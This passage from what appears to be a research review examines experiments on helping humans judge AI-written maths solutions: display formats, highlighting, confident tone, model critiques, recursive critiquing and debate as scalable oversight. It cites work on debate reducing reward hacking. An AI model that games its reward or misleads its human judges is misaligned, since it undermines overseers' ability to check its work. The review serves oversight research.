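| Interactive program | Lines of pseudocode such as "width = 10 × 6", which the reader can step through while a panel lists the current value of each variable |
| Interactive graph | Boxes for the tile counts, the lengths and the area, joined from left to right by lines for the operations |

The three interactive formats also keep the problem on the left of the screen, with a short summary of its key numbers below it. Each quantity has the same colour wherever it appears. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the facts, steps and calculations in each solution, and fixed templates then laid them out, so the steps are the same in all four formats. However, readers of the plain format don't get the summary, so the formats differ in content as well as layout.

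The wrong solutions came from Li and colleagues' dataset of inserted errors. Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates from two American universities, who worked in a classroom without a time limit. They assigned each student to one format at random and excluded four students who averaged less than 20 or more than 400 seconds per solution. The remaining 125 judged ten solutions each.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
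|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Each interactive format did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences among the interactive formats in the share of correct verdicts were not significant, so the graph's lead over the other two could be chance. No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same test statistic, 13.12, for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is probably a copying error. That value is especially implausible for time, where the averages differ by at most 7 seconds and the standard deviations are around 40.

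### What nine wrong solutions in ten can show

Every student saw nine wrong solutions, one for each type of error, and one correct solution, so a student who rejected all ten would have scored above the average in all four groups.

The averages still limit what the hit rates could be. Students who read plain text gave 7.35 correct verdicts out of ten on average, and at most one of those could be for the correct solution. They therefore caught between 6.35 and 7.35 of the nine wrong solutions on average, a hit rate between 70.6% and 81.7%. The same calculation for the graph gives between 84.0% and 95.1%. These ranges don't overlap, so the students who used the graph caught more of the wrong solutions.

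They may also have rejected more correct solutions. With no change in their ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, judges would score 73.7% if they rejected 73% of wrong solutions and 20% of correct ones, and 85.7% if they rejected 88.5% of wrong solutions and 40% of correct ones. These scores almost match the actual ones, so a lower threshold for rejection could explain the whole gain in correct verdicts.

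The results for identifying faulty steps are better evidence. A student who rejected a solution and guessed the step would be right at most a quarter of the time, so extra rejections with guessed steps couldn't raise the share of faulty steps identified by 19 percentage points. Some students may have already suspected the right step and become more willing to name it, but the interactive formats probably made at least some errors easier to see.

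Only about 31 students saw each format, and each student judged just one correct solution, so more detailed reporting of false alarms would not have settled the matter. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced design with all nine types of error would have needed 18 solutions per student, which they considered too tiring. They could have kept to ten solutions per student by using five wrong and five correct ones and rotating the error types between students.

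There is also too little data on each type of error. The formats did not differ significantly for any of the nine types, though the interactive ones usually scored higher. More data on missing steps would be especially useful. A graph of the pen solution would have a box for 3.33 packs, which might make a reader stop, but no box for the rounding that the solver left out.

### Plans, subproblems and templates

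Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six static formats. They obtained these by prompting GPT-5 in different ways, so the wording and the steps differ as well as the layout. The pen solution might look like this in each format:

- A direct answer gives $30, without a request for step-by-step reasoning.
- A plain chain of thought works out 3.33 packs and then $30.
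- Self-consistency samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer.
- Plan-and-solve first states a plan (find the number of packs, then multiply by the price) and then carries it out.
- Least-to-most splits the problem into smaller questions, such as "How many packs does Maya need?", and answers them in order.
- Buffer of Thoughts retrieves a general template for this kind of problem and fills in the numbers.

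The problems came from GSM8K, HotPotQA (factual questions that require several pieces of information) and BBH (mostly logic and symbolic reasoning). Lim and colleagues kept only the problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats, which left 27 of 140 candidates, nine from each source. This rule prevents a format from looking better just because its answers are more often correct, but it also favours problems that are easy for GPT-5.

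They then inserted errors into the solutions to nine of the problems, which produced 42 faulty solutions. Eighteen were for GSM8K problems, eighteen for BBH and six for HotPotQA. Each had one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

Fifty people recruited through classes at Oregon State University completed the study. Each worked on problems from only one source and judged one problem in all six formats, with errors in some versions. For self-consistency, they judged three chains. They could name a faulty step, answer "no error" or say that they couldn't tell where the error was, which counted as a rejection.

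| Format | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Faulty step identified, of all wrong solutions | Average reliance (1–5) | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 26 | 3.32 | 3 |
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 24 | 4.04 | 11 |
| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 46 | 3.37 | 0 |
| Plan-and-solve | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 24 | 3.88 | 13 |
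| Least-to-most | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 26 | 3.52 | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 27 | 3.54 | 7 |

Lim and colleagues count only the wrong solutions where the judge named a step when they calculate how often people found the faulty one. This rate was 95.5% for plain chains of thought, 90.5% for least-to-most solutions and 57.1% for plan-and-solve solutions. The top of the ranking is the same in the table, which counts all wrong solutions.

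People rejected more than 90% of the wrong solutions in every format, so the hit rates differed little. The plain chain of thought had the lowest hit rate, but only by a judgement or two. It also had the lowest false-alarm rate, 7.7%, compared with 19.2% for plan-and-solve and 20.8% for least-to-most. That difference is three judgements out of about 25 and could easily be chance.

The difference in finding the faulty step is larger, but plain chain of thought and plan-and-solve had only six faulty solutions each. A few errors that were unusually easy or hard to spot could have produced much of the difference.

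Solutions are also easier to judge when the problem is repeated. Someone who has seen several versions of the pen solution end in $36 can reject the one that ends in $30 without following its steps. If the inserted errors changed the final answers, this would help explain why people rejected nearly all the wrong solutions but often failed to find the faulty step.

Lim and colleagues give no separate results for GSM8K, which about a third of the participants, roughly 17 people, would have worked on. The other sources don't affect all formats equally. All the faulty HotPotQA solutions were in the least-to-most or Buffer of Thoughts formats, so people who worked on HotPotQA saw only correct solutions in the other four formats. The false-alarm rate for the plain chain of thought therefore includes HotPotQA's factual questions, while its hit rate comes entirely from GSM8K and BBH.

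### Preferred formats and useful formats

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer solutions with plans or subproblems but are better at checking a plain chain of thought. Plan-and-solve beat the plain chain of thought by only 13 votes to 11 as the most helpful format overall. The preference is clearer if least-to-most is counted with plan-and-solve, since 24 of the 50 people chose one of these two structured formats.

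The answers to more specific questions varied. When asked which format helped them evaluate a solution critically, 16 people chose least-to-most and 6 chose the plain chain of thought, although least-to-most had the highest false-alarm rate. When asked which format made incorrect steps easiest to detect, 16 chose the plain chain of thought and 9 chose least-to-most. Many people therefore recognised an advantage of the plain format even if they preferred another overall.

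This may be because a plan makes a solution look organised without making its steps easier to check. In a separate task, the plan didn't seem to help participants pick the step that contributed most to the final answer. Agreement was low for every format, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30 for the plain chain of thought, 0.26 for plan-and-solve and 0.19 for least-to-most.

A plan can also put the same mistake in two places. In the pen problem, the plan might say to divide 40 by 12 and multiply the result by $9, and the calculation would then follow those steps. A reader could blame the plan or the calculation, and the experimenter would mark one of those choices wrong. This may have happened in the plan-and-solve condition, where none of the 12 people who found the recorded step gave the recorded type of error, compared with 10 of 21 for the plain chain of thought. So part of the difference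 in finding faulty steps may come from ambiguous errors instead of poorer checking.

People said they would rely most on the plain chain of thought and second most on plan-and-solve, but these ratings don't show whether their trust was justified. The ratings were for a different problem from the one in the error-detection task, and Lim and colleagues inserted no errors into that problem's solutions. Testing whether a format produces over-reliance would also require ratings of wrong solutions.

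Preference and performance matched more closely in Zhou and colleagues' study. Plain text got the lowest ratings and the lowest scores, and the graph got the highest ratings for overall satisfaction. But the program got the highest ratings for engagement, and the interactive text, which had the lowest accuracy of the three interactive formats, got the highest ratings as a way students would like to study mathematics. Each student used only one format, so none of them compared the formats directly.

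### Whether the two studies conflict

Plain text ranked last in one study, but a plain chain of thought ranked first in the other. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to plain text | The same steps with colours, a summary and controls | Differently worded solutions with plans, subproblems or templates |
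| Interactive | Yes, except for plain text | No |
| Inserted errors | Nine types | Two types |
| Share of judgements on wrong solutions | 90% | 43% |
| Judges | 125, with one format each | 50, with all six formats |
| Problems | A different one for each solution | One problem in every format |
| Subject | Grade-school mathematics | Grade-school mathematics, logic and factual questions |

The first difference is probably the most important. The interactive formats gave readers tools for checking the existing steps, while a plan or template only gives them more text to check. Both results would make sense if people benefit from help comparing a step to the problem but not from more description of the steps. Neither study tests this directly, since Zhou and colleagues had no planned solutions and Lim and colleagues had no interactive ones.

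The error types matter too. A wrong calculation is visible in a single line of a plain chain of thought, so a better display may not help much. Zhou and colleagues' students also had to find missing steps, wrong units and misquoted numbers. Their hit rate with plain text was at most 82%, which left more room for improvement than the 92% in the other study.

### Highlighting

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested in *HoT* whether colour helps readers compare a solution with the problem. They had models mark the key facts in a question and the places in the solution that use them. In the pen problem, the "12", the "$9" and the "40" might each have their own colour, repeated wherever they appear in the steps.

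The test used 30 correct and 30 wrong responses each from GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems, and DROP, which asks questions about a passage of text. The errors occurred naturally. Sixty-three students each judged ten responses, either all highlighted or all plain, with at most two minutes per response. Nguyen and colleagues made the plain versions by removing the highlights, so both groups read the same words.

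| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong responses rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Seconds per response | 62.4 | 47.3 |

Readers of highlighted responses were about a quarter faster, but they missed many more errors. Their balanced accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 75.5% without highlights. When everyone's verdicts are combined, *d'* falls from 1.39 to 1.14 and the criterion rises from 0.11 to 0.45, so the highlights mostly made people more willing to accept a response. The share of wrong responses that readers rejected fell by about 2.6 standard errors, assuming the groups were equal in size. The share of correct responses they accepted rose by less than one standard error, which could be chance.

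Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice because models are usually right. By their figures, this holds if fewer than about 25% of responses are wrong. If 10% are wrong, readers would be right 81.5% of the time with highlights and 78.2% without, but someone who accepted every response would be right 90% of the time. The faster reading is an advantage only if the time saved is worth the missed errors.

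The pen solution suggests why highlights can mislead. All its numbers come from the problem, so matching colours would make it look well supported. But the model ignored the restriction to whole packs, so it probably wouldn't highlight it. A reader who checks that the colours match may feel they have tested the solution, although this check can't detect that kind of error.

Zhou and colleagues took the idea of using colour from this work and included it in their interactive formats. Students using those formats caught more errors, but they also had the other features and no time limit, and nine out of ten solutions were wrong, which may have made them suspicious. The study therefore doesn't show what the colours contributed. An experiment with colours alone, on the same grade-school solutions and with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones, would show whether the colours help or harm.

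### Tone

A solution can sound more or less certain without any change to its steps or layout. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested the effect of tone on moral judgements, not mathematics. They used a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour in a situation, given as an image and a short description, was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and introduced an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail into the rest. They then changed a few words to vary the tone, using "might" and "perhaps" in a hedged version and "definitely" and "obvious" in a confident one.

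Each of 800 people read one example and said whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged examples, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone did not significantly affect how much they agreed with the conclusion or trusted the model.

Park and colleagues describe this as confident language suppressing error detection. But the rates for the three tones seem to include the flawless examples. People reported errors in 15.5% of the flawless examples, 39.4% of those with omissions, 69.0% of those with contradictions and 66.3% of those with invented details. If each kind was equally common, the average is 47.6% for all four kinds and 58.2% for the three flawed kinds. The rates for the three tones average 46.0%, which is much closer to 47.6%. Confident wording may therefore have led people to report fewer errors in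 flawless examples as well as flawed ones, and the result could be partly or entirely a change in how readily people reported errors rather than how well they detected them. The effect was largest for omissions, which is some evidence that people did miss more real errors.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Xu and Malkin found signs of widespread chatbot use, so some of the error reports may reflect a chatbot's judgement rather than a participant's.

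People also seemed to judge the reasoning by its conclusion. They reported errors in 4% of the flawless examples when the conclusion matched the benchmark's label and in 27% when it didn't. In mathematics, a judge who has already worked out that Maya must pay $36 may likewise look harder for a faulty step in the solution that gives $30.

Tone probably matters less in a solution to a grade-school math problem than in an answer to a moral question, because a line such as 40 / 12 = 3.33 leaves little room for "perhaps" or "definitely". An argument about the solution has much more room for such words, so "Step 2 is clearly wrong" might persuade more judges than "Step 2 may be wrong", even if the reason given is the same. An experimenter who compares critiques with arguments for acceptance therefore has to use the same tone in both, or a difference in confidence could be mistaken for a difference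 in the quality of the reasons.

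## Giving judges a critique of the solution

A critique claims that a particular step in a solution is wrong, whereas a better display only helps the judge examine the steps. A limited search found no experiment that scored people's verdicts on AI-written mathematics with and without a model's critiques, but two studies come close. One gave critiques to expert graders of proofs but didn't compare their accuracy with and without the critiques. The other made that comparison, but its participants answered multiple-choice questions instead of judging a single solution.

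In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs that six models had written for competition problems. The judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, the grading page began to show a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini that pointed out possible gaps and missing steps. The researchers told o4-mini not to give a verdict.

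The judges reported that the summaries made them faster and better at detecting errors, but people can find an argument helpful without judging any better. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts once the summaries appeared, and took this as a sign that the summaries hadn't biased them. It is also slight evidence against a large benefit, because judges who caught many more errors with o4-mini's help should have agreed with it more often. The comparison is weak evidence for either conclusion, since the mix of problems and the grading instructions changed during the four weeks of work.

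Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If their mistakes are independent, each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, because 0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.905. The true error rate could be higher, since two people who read the same summary may miss the same error. Most of the disagreements happened because one judge missed an error, so a good critique could help even experts. Hiding the summary for a random half of the proofs would have shown how much it helped the judges.

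### From a search to a check

Without a critique, a judge of the pen solution has to check the division, the multiplication and the units, and also realize that the shop sells only whole packs, which isn't stated. A judge who reads this in a critique has only that claim to check.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on research-level proofs with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge. The area under the model's ROC curve was 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged whether one proposed error was real and serious. Checking one claim was therefore much easier for the model than judging a whole proof. However, the two figures come from different tasks, and some of the proposed errors may have been easy to dismiss. People may also benefit less than the model did from having a single claim to check.

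*Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) describes a similar gap with papers on economic theory. AI models followed an objection well once someone pointed it out, but did not conclude on their own that a published result was wrong.

A critique can still miss the error. It could object that 3.33 × 9 is 29.97, not 30, which is true but harmless. A judge who dismisses that objection may then assume the rest of the pen solution is fine. A critique can also invent an error. If the solution correctly charges for four packs, a critique could claim that 40 pens at 75 cents each cost only $30.

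The judge may also be unable to check the claim, which is common in research mathematics. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a report on the system of that name, describes a wrong proof that the system's critic accepted. Human referees rejected it because it relied on a technical claim that the cited references did not prove. When the developers gave the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, it partly identified this weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It recognised how much was missing only after it was given a human solution.

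### How much a critique can help

A simple model shows how these failures combine. Six numbers describe the critic and the judge:

- *h* is how often the critique names a real error in a wrong solution.
- *a* is how often the judge accepts that critique.
- *u* is how often the judge rejects a wrong solution unaided.
- *f* is how often the critique names a false error in a correct solution.
- *b* is how often the judge accepts that critique.
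- *v* is how often the judge rejects a correct solution unaided.

If judges behave as they would unaided whenever the critique names no such error, then:

hit rate = *ha* + (1 − *h*)*u*

false-alarm rate = *fb* + (1 − *f*)*v*

Suppose, using made-up values, that *h* = 0.7, *a* = 0.9, *u* = 0.5, *f* = 0.4 and *v* = 0.15. The result then depends on how readily judges believe false critiques.

| | Unaided | Judges accept 40% of false critiques | Judges accept 80% of false critiques |
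|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 78% | 78% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 25% | 41% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.5% | 76.5% | 68.5% |
| Sensitivity (*d'*) | 1.04 | 1.45 | 1.00 |

In the last column, balanced accuracy is still one point higher than without critiques, but sensitivity is slightly lower. The critiques have therefore only made these judges more willing to reject solutions.

Subtracting the unaided rates gives the change in balanced accuracy:

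change = [*h*(*a* − *u*) − *f*(*b* − *v*)] / 2

A critique therefore adds little if it finds errors that judges would have found anyway (*a* close to *u*). It does harm if the second product is larger than the first, which happens in this example once judges accept more than 85% of false critiques. Judges could accept a larger share of false critiques without harm if the critic made fewer of them. If *f* were 0.15 instead of 0.4, judges who accepted 80% of false critiques would still reach 76.6%.

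The formula overestimates the hit rate if the critic and the judge tend to catch the same errors. Suppose that without critiques, judges would catch 65% of the errors the critic names but only 15% of the ones it misses, which still averages to 50%. The hit rate with critiques is then 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 67.5%, and balanced accuracy with *b* = 0.4 rises only to 71.3%. An experimenter would want a critic that finds the errors people miss, even if it finds fewer errors overall.

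Judges may also react when a critic finds no errors. If they take this as proof that the solution is correct, they will reject fewer of the wrong solutions it misses than they would have without the critic.

As before, the effect on overall accuracy depends on what share of the solutions are wrong. If only 10% are wrong, judges in the example are right 81.5% of the time without critiques but 75.3% of the time with them, even when they accept only 40% of the wrong solutions.

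### People who critique solutions and critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) measured people's accuracy on mathematics with and without critiques, to find out whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether judging a critique of a critique is easier still. (The lead author is not the Wen of the RLHF experiment described earlier.)

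The 32 participants were graduates, 22 with a background in science or engineering. Most had scored about 100 out of 150 in mathematics in their school-leaving examination, and most had worked full-time as annotators. One task had 64 multiple-choice questions of moderate difficulty from Chinese high-school mathematics tests.

At the first stage, participants answered the questions. At the second, each participant read two people's solutions to a question, wrote a critique comparing them and gave their own answer. At each later stage, participants also read two critiques from the previous stage. People wrote all the solutions and critiques in this part of the study.

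| Stage | Accuracy | Minutes per question | Majority vote of answers with the same total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.3% | 14.6 | |
| Critique | 82.5% | 14.6 | |
| Critique of critiques | 90.6% | 15.5 | 81.8% (five answers) |
| One level further | 93.8% | 14.1 | 85.9% (seven answers) |

Accuracy rose at every stage, but so did the number of people who had worked on each question. By the third stage, the two solutions, two critiques and critique of those critiques had taken about 74 minutes in total. Five people could have answered the question independently and voted in that time, which is why Wen and colleagues include the last column.

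Pooling answers explains much of the improvement. A vote of five answers raises accuracy from 66.3% to 81.8%, and critiques of critiques add another 8.8 points, or five or six of the 64 questions. The second stage looks more impressive, because two solutions and a critique do as well as the five-answer vote but take about 44 minutes instead of 73.

The same question arises about the 8.1-point rise in accuracy from critiques to critiques of critiques. A vote among critiques that takes a similar total effort reaches 86.6%, so about half of this gain could come from combining opinions. The other half amounts to two or three more questions answered correctly. Practice may also have contributed, because each stage could begin only after the previous one, and the researchers held feedback sessions along the way.

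Critiques also helped less in some other subjects. On questions about patterns in figures, the critique of critiques beat the vote of five answers by only 1.6 points.

### Model critiques in the same experiment

Wen and colleagues then had people judge mathematical solutions with model-written critiques. They replaced the human-written solutions and critiques with text from two models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B. They used the hardest multiple-choice questions from the same kind of test, excluding those that a model always or never answered correctly.

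| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 46.1% | 63.3% |
| People alone | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| People who read two model solutions | 53.1% | 68.8% |
| People who also read two model critiques | 56.3% | 70.3% |
| People who also read two critiques of those critiques | 54.7% | 65.6% |

The third and fourth rows come closest to directly testing whether critiques help. Adding critiques to the solutions raised accuracy by 3.1 points with the smaller model and 1.6 points with the larger one, which is two questions and one question out of 64. A further layer of critiques removed some or all of the gain. Wen and colleagues emphasise that people did better than the model whose output they were reading, but people already had most of that advantage after reading only the solutions. Wen and colleagues report no voting baseline for this part, so the improvement over either people or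 the model alone may also come from pooling.

Judges could learn little from the models' critiques. Each critique ended with an answer, which was right 47.7% of the time for the smaller model and 61.7% for the larger, almost the same as for the models' original solutions. Readers could learn from the human critiques in the first part because those were far more accurate than the human solutions.

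A separate test suggests why model critiques were so weak. Wen and colleagues gave another model, Qwen2.5-14B, pairs of solutions to questions that it often got wrong. Its critique reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when exactly one solution was right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong, so a critic like this mostly repeats the answers it is given. All these models are much weaker at mathematics than current ones, so the small gains don't show what a good critic could do.

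Wen and colleagues' task also differs from judging a solution, because participants chose an answer from a list and could do so by solving the problem themselves. The results therefore include no hit rate or false-alarm rate, and can't show whether critiques led people to reject correct solutions.

### Earlier results on summaries and code

Researchers had tested model-written critiques some years earlier, but in subjects other than mathematics. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of short texts. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Other people had planted some of these flaws to mislead readers. But a summary has no answer key, and almost every summary has some flaw, so counting flaws can't show whether people became better at telling good summaries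 from bad ones.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) also measured false complaints in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a critic model to find errors in model-written code, partly on programs in which people had inserted bugs. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and for naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. It also reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial issues. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

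The people in the second study filtered out some false critiques, so *b* in the model above was below 1. They could read and run code, which may have made false critiques easier to recognise than false claims about a proof.

### How often critiques of mathematics are right

Nobody seems to have measured *a* and *b* for people reading model critiques of mathematics, but several studies from 2026 provide evidence about *h* and *f*. They usually report the share of a critic's complaints that are real, which also depends on how many of the solutions are wrong. If *h* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.4, and we ignore false complaints about wrong solutions, 64% of the critiques are right when half the solutions are wrong, but only 16% are right when a tenth are. A critic that looks excellent on a set with many errors can therefore make mostly false complaints when most solutions are correct.

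In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed 29 errors that a model judge had reported in AI-written proofs and confirmed 26. The judge made the same mistake in the other three. It had compared the proofs with a longer human proof and reported a missing case as an error, though the statement to be proved didn't require that case. Errors are easier to find with a human proof for comparison, which critics of new mathematics don't have.

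*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) suggests that a model's criticism of a proof is more reliable if the model makes it repeatedly. The model checked each proof eight times, and people then read 600 of the proofs.

| Checks that found no error | Share of proofs in which people found a substantive error |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 7.5% |
| 7 of 8 | 30.2% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 76.4% |

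When only one of eight checks reported an error, people accepted the proof 68.4% of the time. A judge who sees a single critique can't tell whether the model would make the same complaint every time or only once in eight attempts. An experimenter could show judges how often the complaint recurred, or drop the rare ones. But checks that agree can still be wrong, since people found substantive errors in 7.5% of the proofs that passed all eight.

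Some complaints are true but unimportant. *SnapJudge* (2026) addresses this by telling the model that every published proof has defects and asking how much work a repair would take. GPT-5.6 Sol scored proofs from machine-learning papers on a scale from 0 to 10. It gave 5 or more to 12 of 17 proofs (71%) in which reviewers pointed out a flaw, and to 2 of 13 (15%) that reviewers described as correct. These rates look like *h* and *f*, but the samples are tiny and a high score doesn't mean that the model found the flaw the reviewers meant.

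A critic's verdict can also depend on whether it has followed the earlier work. On one research problem, a ProofCouncil critic that had done so accepted incomplete versions of a proof seven times, while a critic with no memory of the earlier discussion rejected them all. *ProofCouncil* also reports that on another problem the critic rejected the solution at every stage, even though human referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions.

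### Proposing errors and then validating them

A critic that searches harder for errors will also report more false ones. To address this, Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, separates the search from the check. One model, the proposer, looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half, and then in each quarter. It always has the full text as context, because steps read in isolation can look unjustified. A second model, the validator, examines each proposed error 16 times and classifies it each time as false, minor or substantial. OSVerify scores the solution by the proposed error that the validator most often calls substantial, and rejects the solution if that score passes a threshold.

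The aim is to catch as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting very few correct ones. Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a vote of 16 verdicts on the whole solution. The table gives the hit rate (the share of wrong solutions caught) for gpt-oss-120b with a false-alarm rate (the share of correct solutions rejected) of at most 5%. Nie and colleagues call these the "true negative rate" and "false negative rate" because they treat correct solutions as the positive class. The numbers of solutions come from Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

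| Test set | Wrong and correct solutions | Vote | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 58 and 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 163 and 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 59 and 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The gain on research problems would save experts a good deal of reading. If one proof in ten is correct, an expert has to read ten unfiltered proofs for each correct one. By Nie and colleagues' formula, filtering with the vote reduces this to about seven, and filtering with OSVerify reduces it to about five.

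The figures are uncertain because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for the test, and a 5% limit on false alarms allows only one among 35 correct proofs. A new set of proofs could easily produce more. In Putnam100, the correct solutions are official ones and the wrong solutions come from models, so a checker could partly succeed by recognising the style of model-written text. This may explain why training the validator helped most there.

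Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak models in these tests. When they had OSVerify review 11 OpenAI preprints using stronger models, it found mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, also describes a draft number theory proof in which twelve rounds of review by other AI systems had found no errors. OSVerify found one and suggested repairs for the three places it affected.

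These cases show that a critic can now find errors in research mathematics that other automatic reviewers miss. They don't include a count of false complaints, so they are much better evidence about *h* than about *f*. An expert who must reject five imaginary errors to find one real error may be no better off. People confirmed the errors afterwards in every case, but Nie and colleagues did not test whether reading OSVerify's critiques made people more accurate or faster.

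Zhu and colleagues built the criticism into the solution by having a model compare its solution with other solutions to the same problem and rewrite it to bring out any inconsistencies. Model judges then assessed mathematical answers more accurately. Rewriting the solutions in a different style, or with wording that reflected the model's confidence, did not consistently help, which suggests that the judges needed the information from the other solutions.

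### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A critique can be right that a solution is wrong without identifying the error. If an annotator rejects the $30 answer because 3.33 × 9 is really 29.97, the rejection counts as a hit, but the same annotator would have rejected a correct solution with the same rounding. The model above leaves this out because it is built on the assumption that judges ignore false critiques of wrong solutions. Judges who believe those critiques raise the measured hit rate without understanding the error.

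In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people rate critiques from CriticBench, a benchmark of reasoning problems that scores a critique only by its verdict.

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

Nearly a third of the critiques with the right verdict were of low quality (26.0 out of 81.3). If critics in 2026 still behave this way, a test that checks only their verdicts will overstate *h*. People also gave a high rating to most of the critiques with a *wrong* verdict. Some of these may have contained useful observations, but a well-written critique may also impress people even when its conclusion is false.

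Tang and colleagues propose judging a critique by whether the model that wrote it can use it to produce a correct solution. This test would show that the complaint about 29.97 is wrong, since acting on it gives $29.97 instead of $36. But a model can ignore its critique and solve the problem from scratch, so they tried to prevent this with instructions and a later check. Asking human judges which step is wrong serves a similar purpose.

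Students' reactions to AI feedback roughly indicate how often people might believe a false critique. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), entrants to the German Physics Olympiad rated whether model feedback on their solutions seemed factually correct, and two researchers independently checked the feedback. Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation*, apparently describing the same study, reports that about a fifth of the feedback was wrong and that students noticed this in 2 of 38 cases.

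If judges of mathematics accepted false critiques that often, *b* would be about 0.95, and critiques would do harm in the worked example. But the students were reading feedback on their own physics work, and missing a mistake in feedback is different from rejecting a correct solution because of it. Some mistakes are also easier to notice than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes feedback on a statistics question about dogs and cats that mentioned birds and fish, which any student would notice, but also convincing, wrong explanations of statistical concepts. Over-reliance on AI also extends to teachers and to grades. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that teachers corrected an unfairly low grade less when they believed an AI had given it.

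## Giving judges arguments for both verdicts

A critique gives the judge only the case against a solution. In a debate, a second adviser defends the solution, and the judge decides between them. A limited search found no experiment in which people judged AI-written mathematics after reading generated arguments for both verdicts. Models have judged debates about mathematics, for example in the work of Kenton and colleagues, in *Inference only debate experiments using math problems*, and in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The experiments with human judges cover stories, film reviews, public health, law and other subjects, but not mathematics, and in several of them people also wrote the arguments.

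### The case for opposing arguments

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Their proposal assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one, that the opposing debater will point out the flaw in a false claim, and that the judge will recognise the flaw as real.

In the pen problem, the adviser who defends $30 has to explain how Maya buys a third of a pack. It can reply that the problem intends a price per pen, but the opponent can point out that the problem gives only a price per pack. The false answer is therefore harder to defend under questioning, but it is easier to defend in a single sentence because 40 × 75 cents is one multiplication, while the case for $36 depends on a convention that the problem never states.

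The opponent can only point out a flaw that it has found. The two advisers are often copies of one model, so if that model wrote the $30 solution and failed to account for whole packs, the copy assigned to attack it may make the same mistake. It still has to argue for rejection, so it might object that 3.33 × 9 is 29.97. The number of rounds also matters. If there is only one round and the advisers write at the same time, the judge reads the 75-cent argument and the whole-pack argument, but neither adviser explains that the second refutes the first. With another round, the opponent can add that a pen costs 75 cents only if Maya buys full packs.

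This flaw is easy to recognise because most adults know that shops don't split packs. A flaw is much harder to recognise when the advisers disagree about whether a theorem applies. A judge who couldn't check the solution may not be able to settle that disagreement either.

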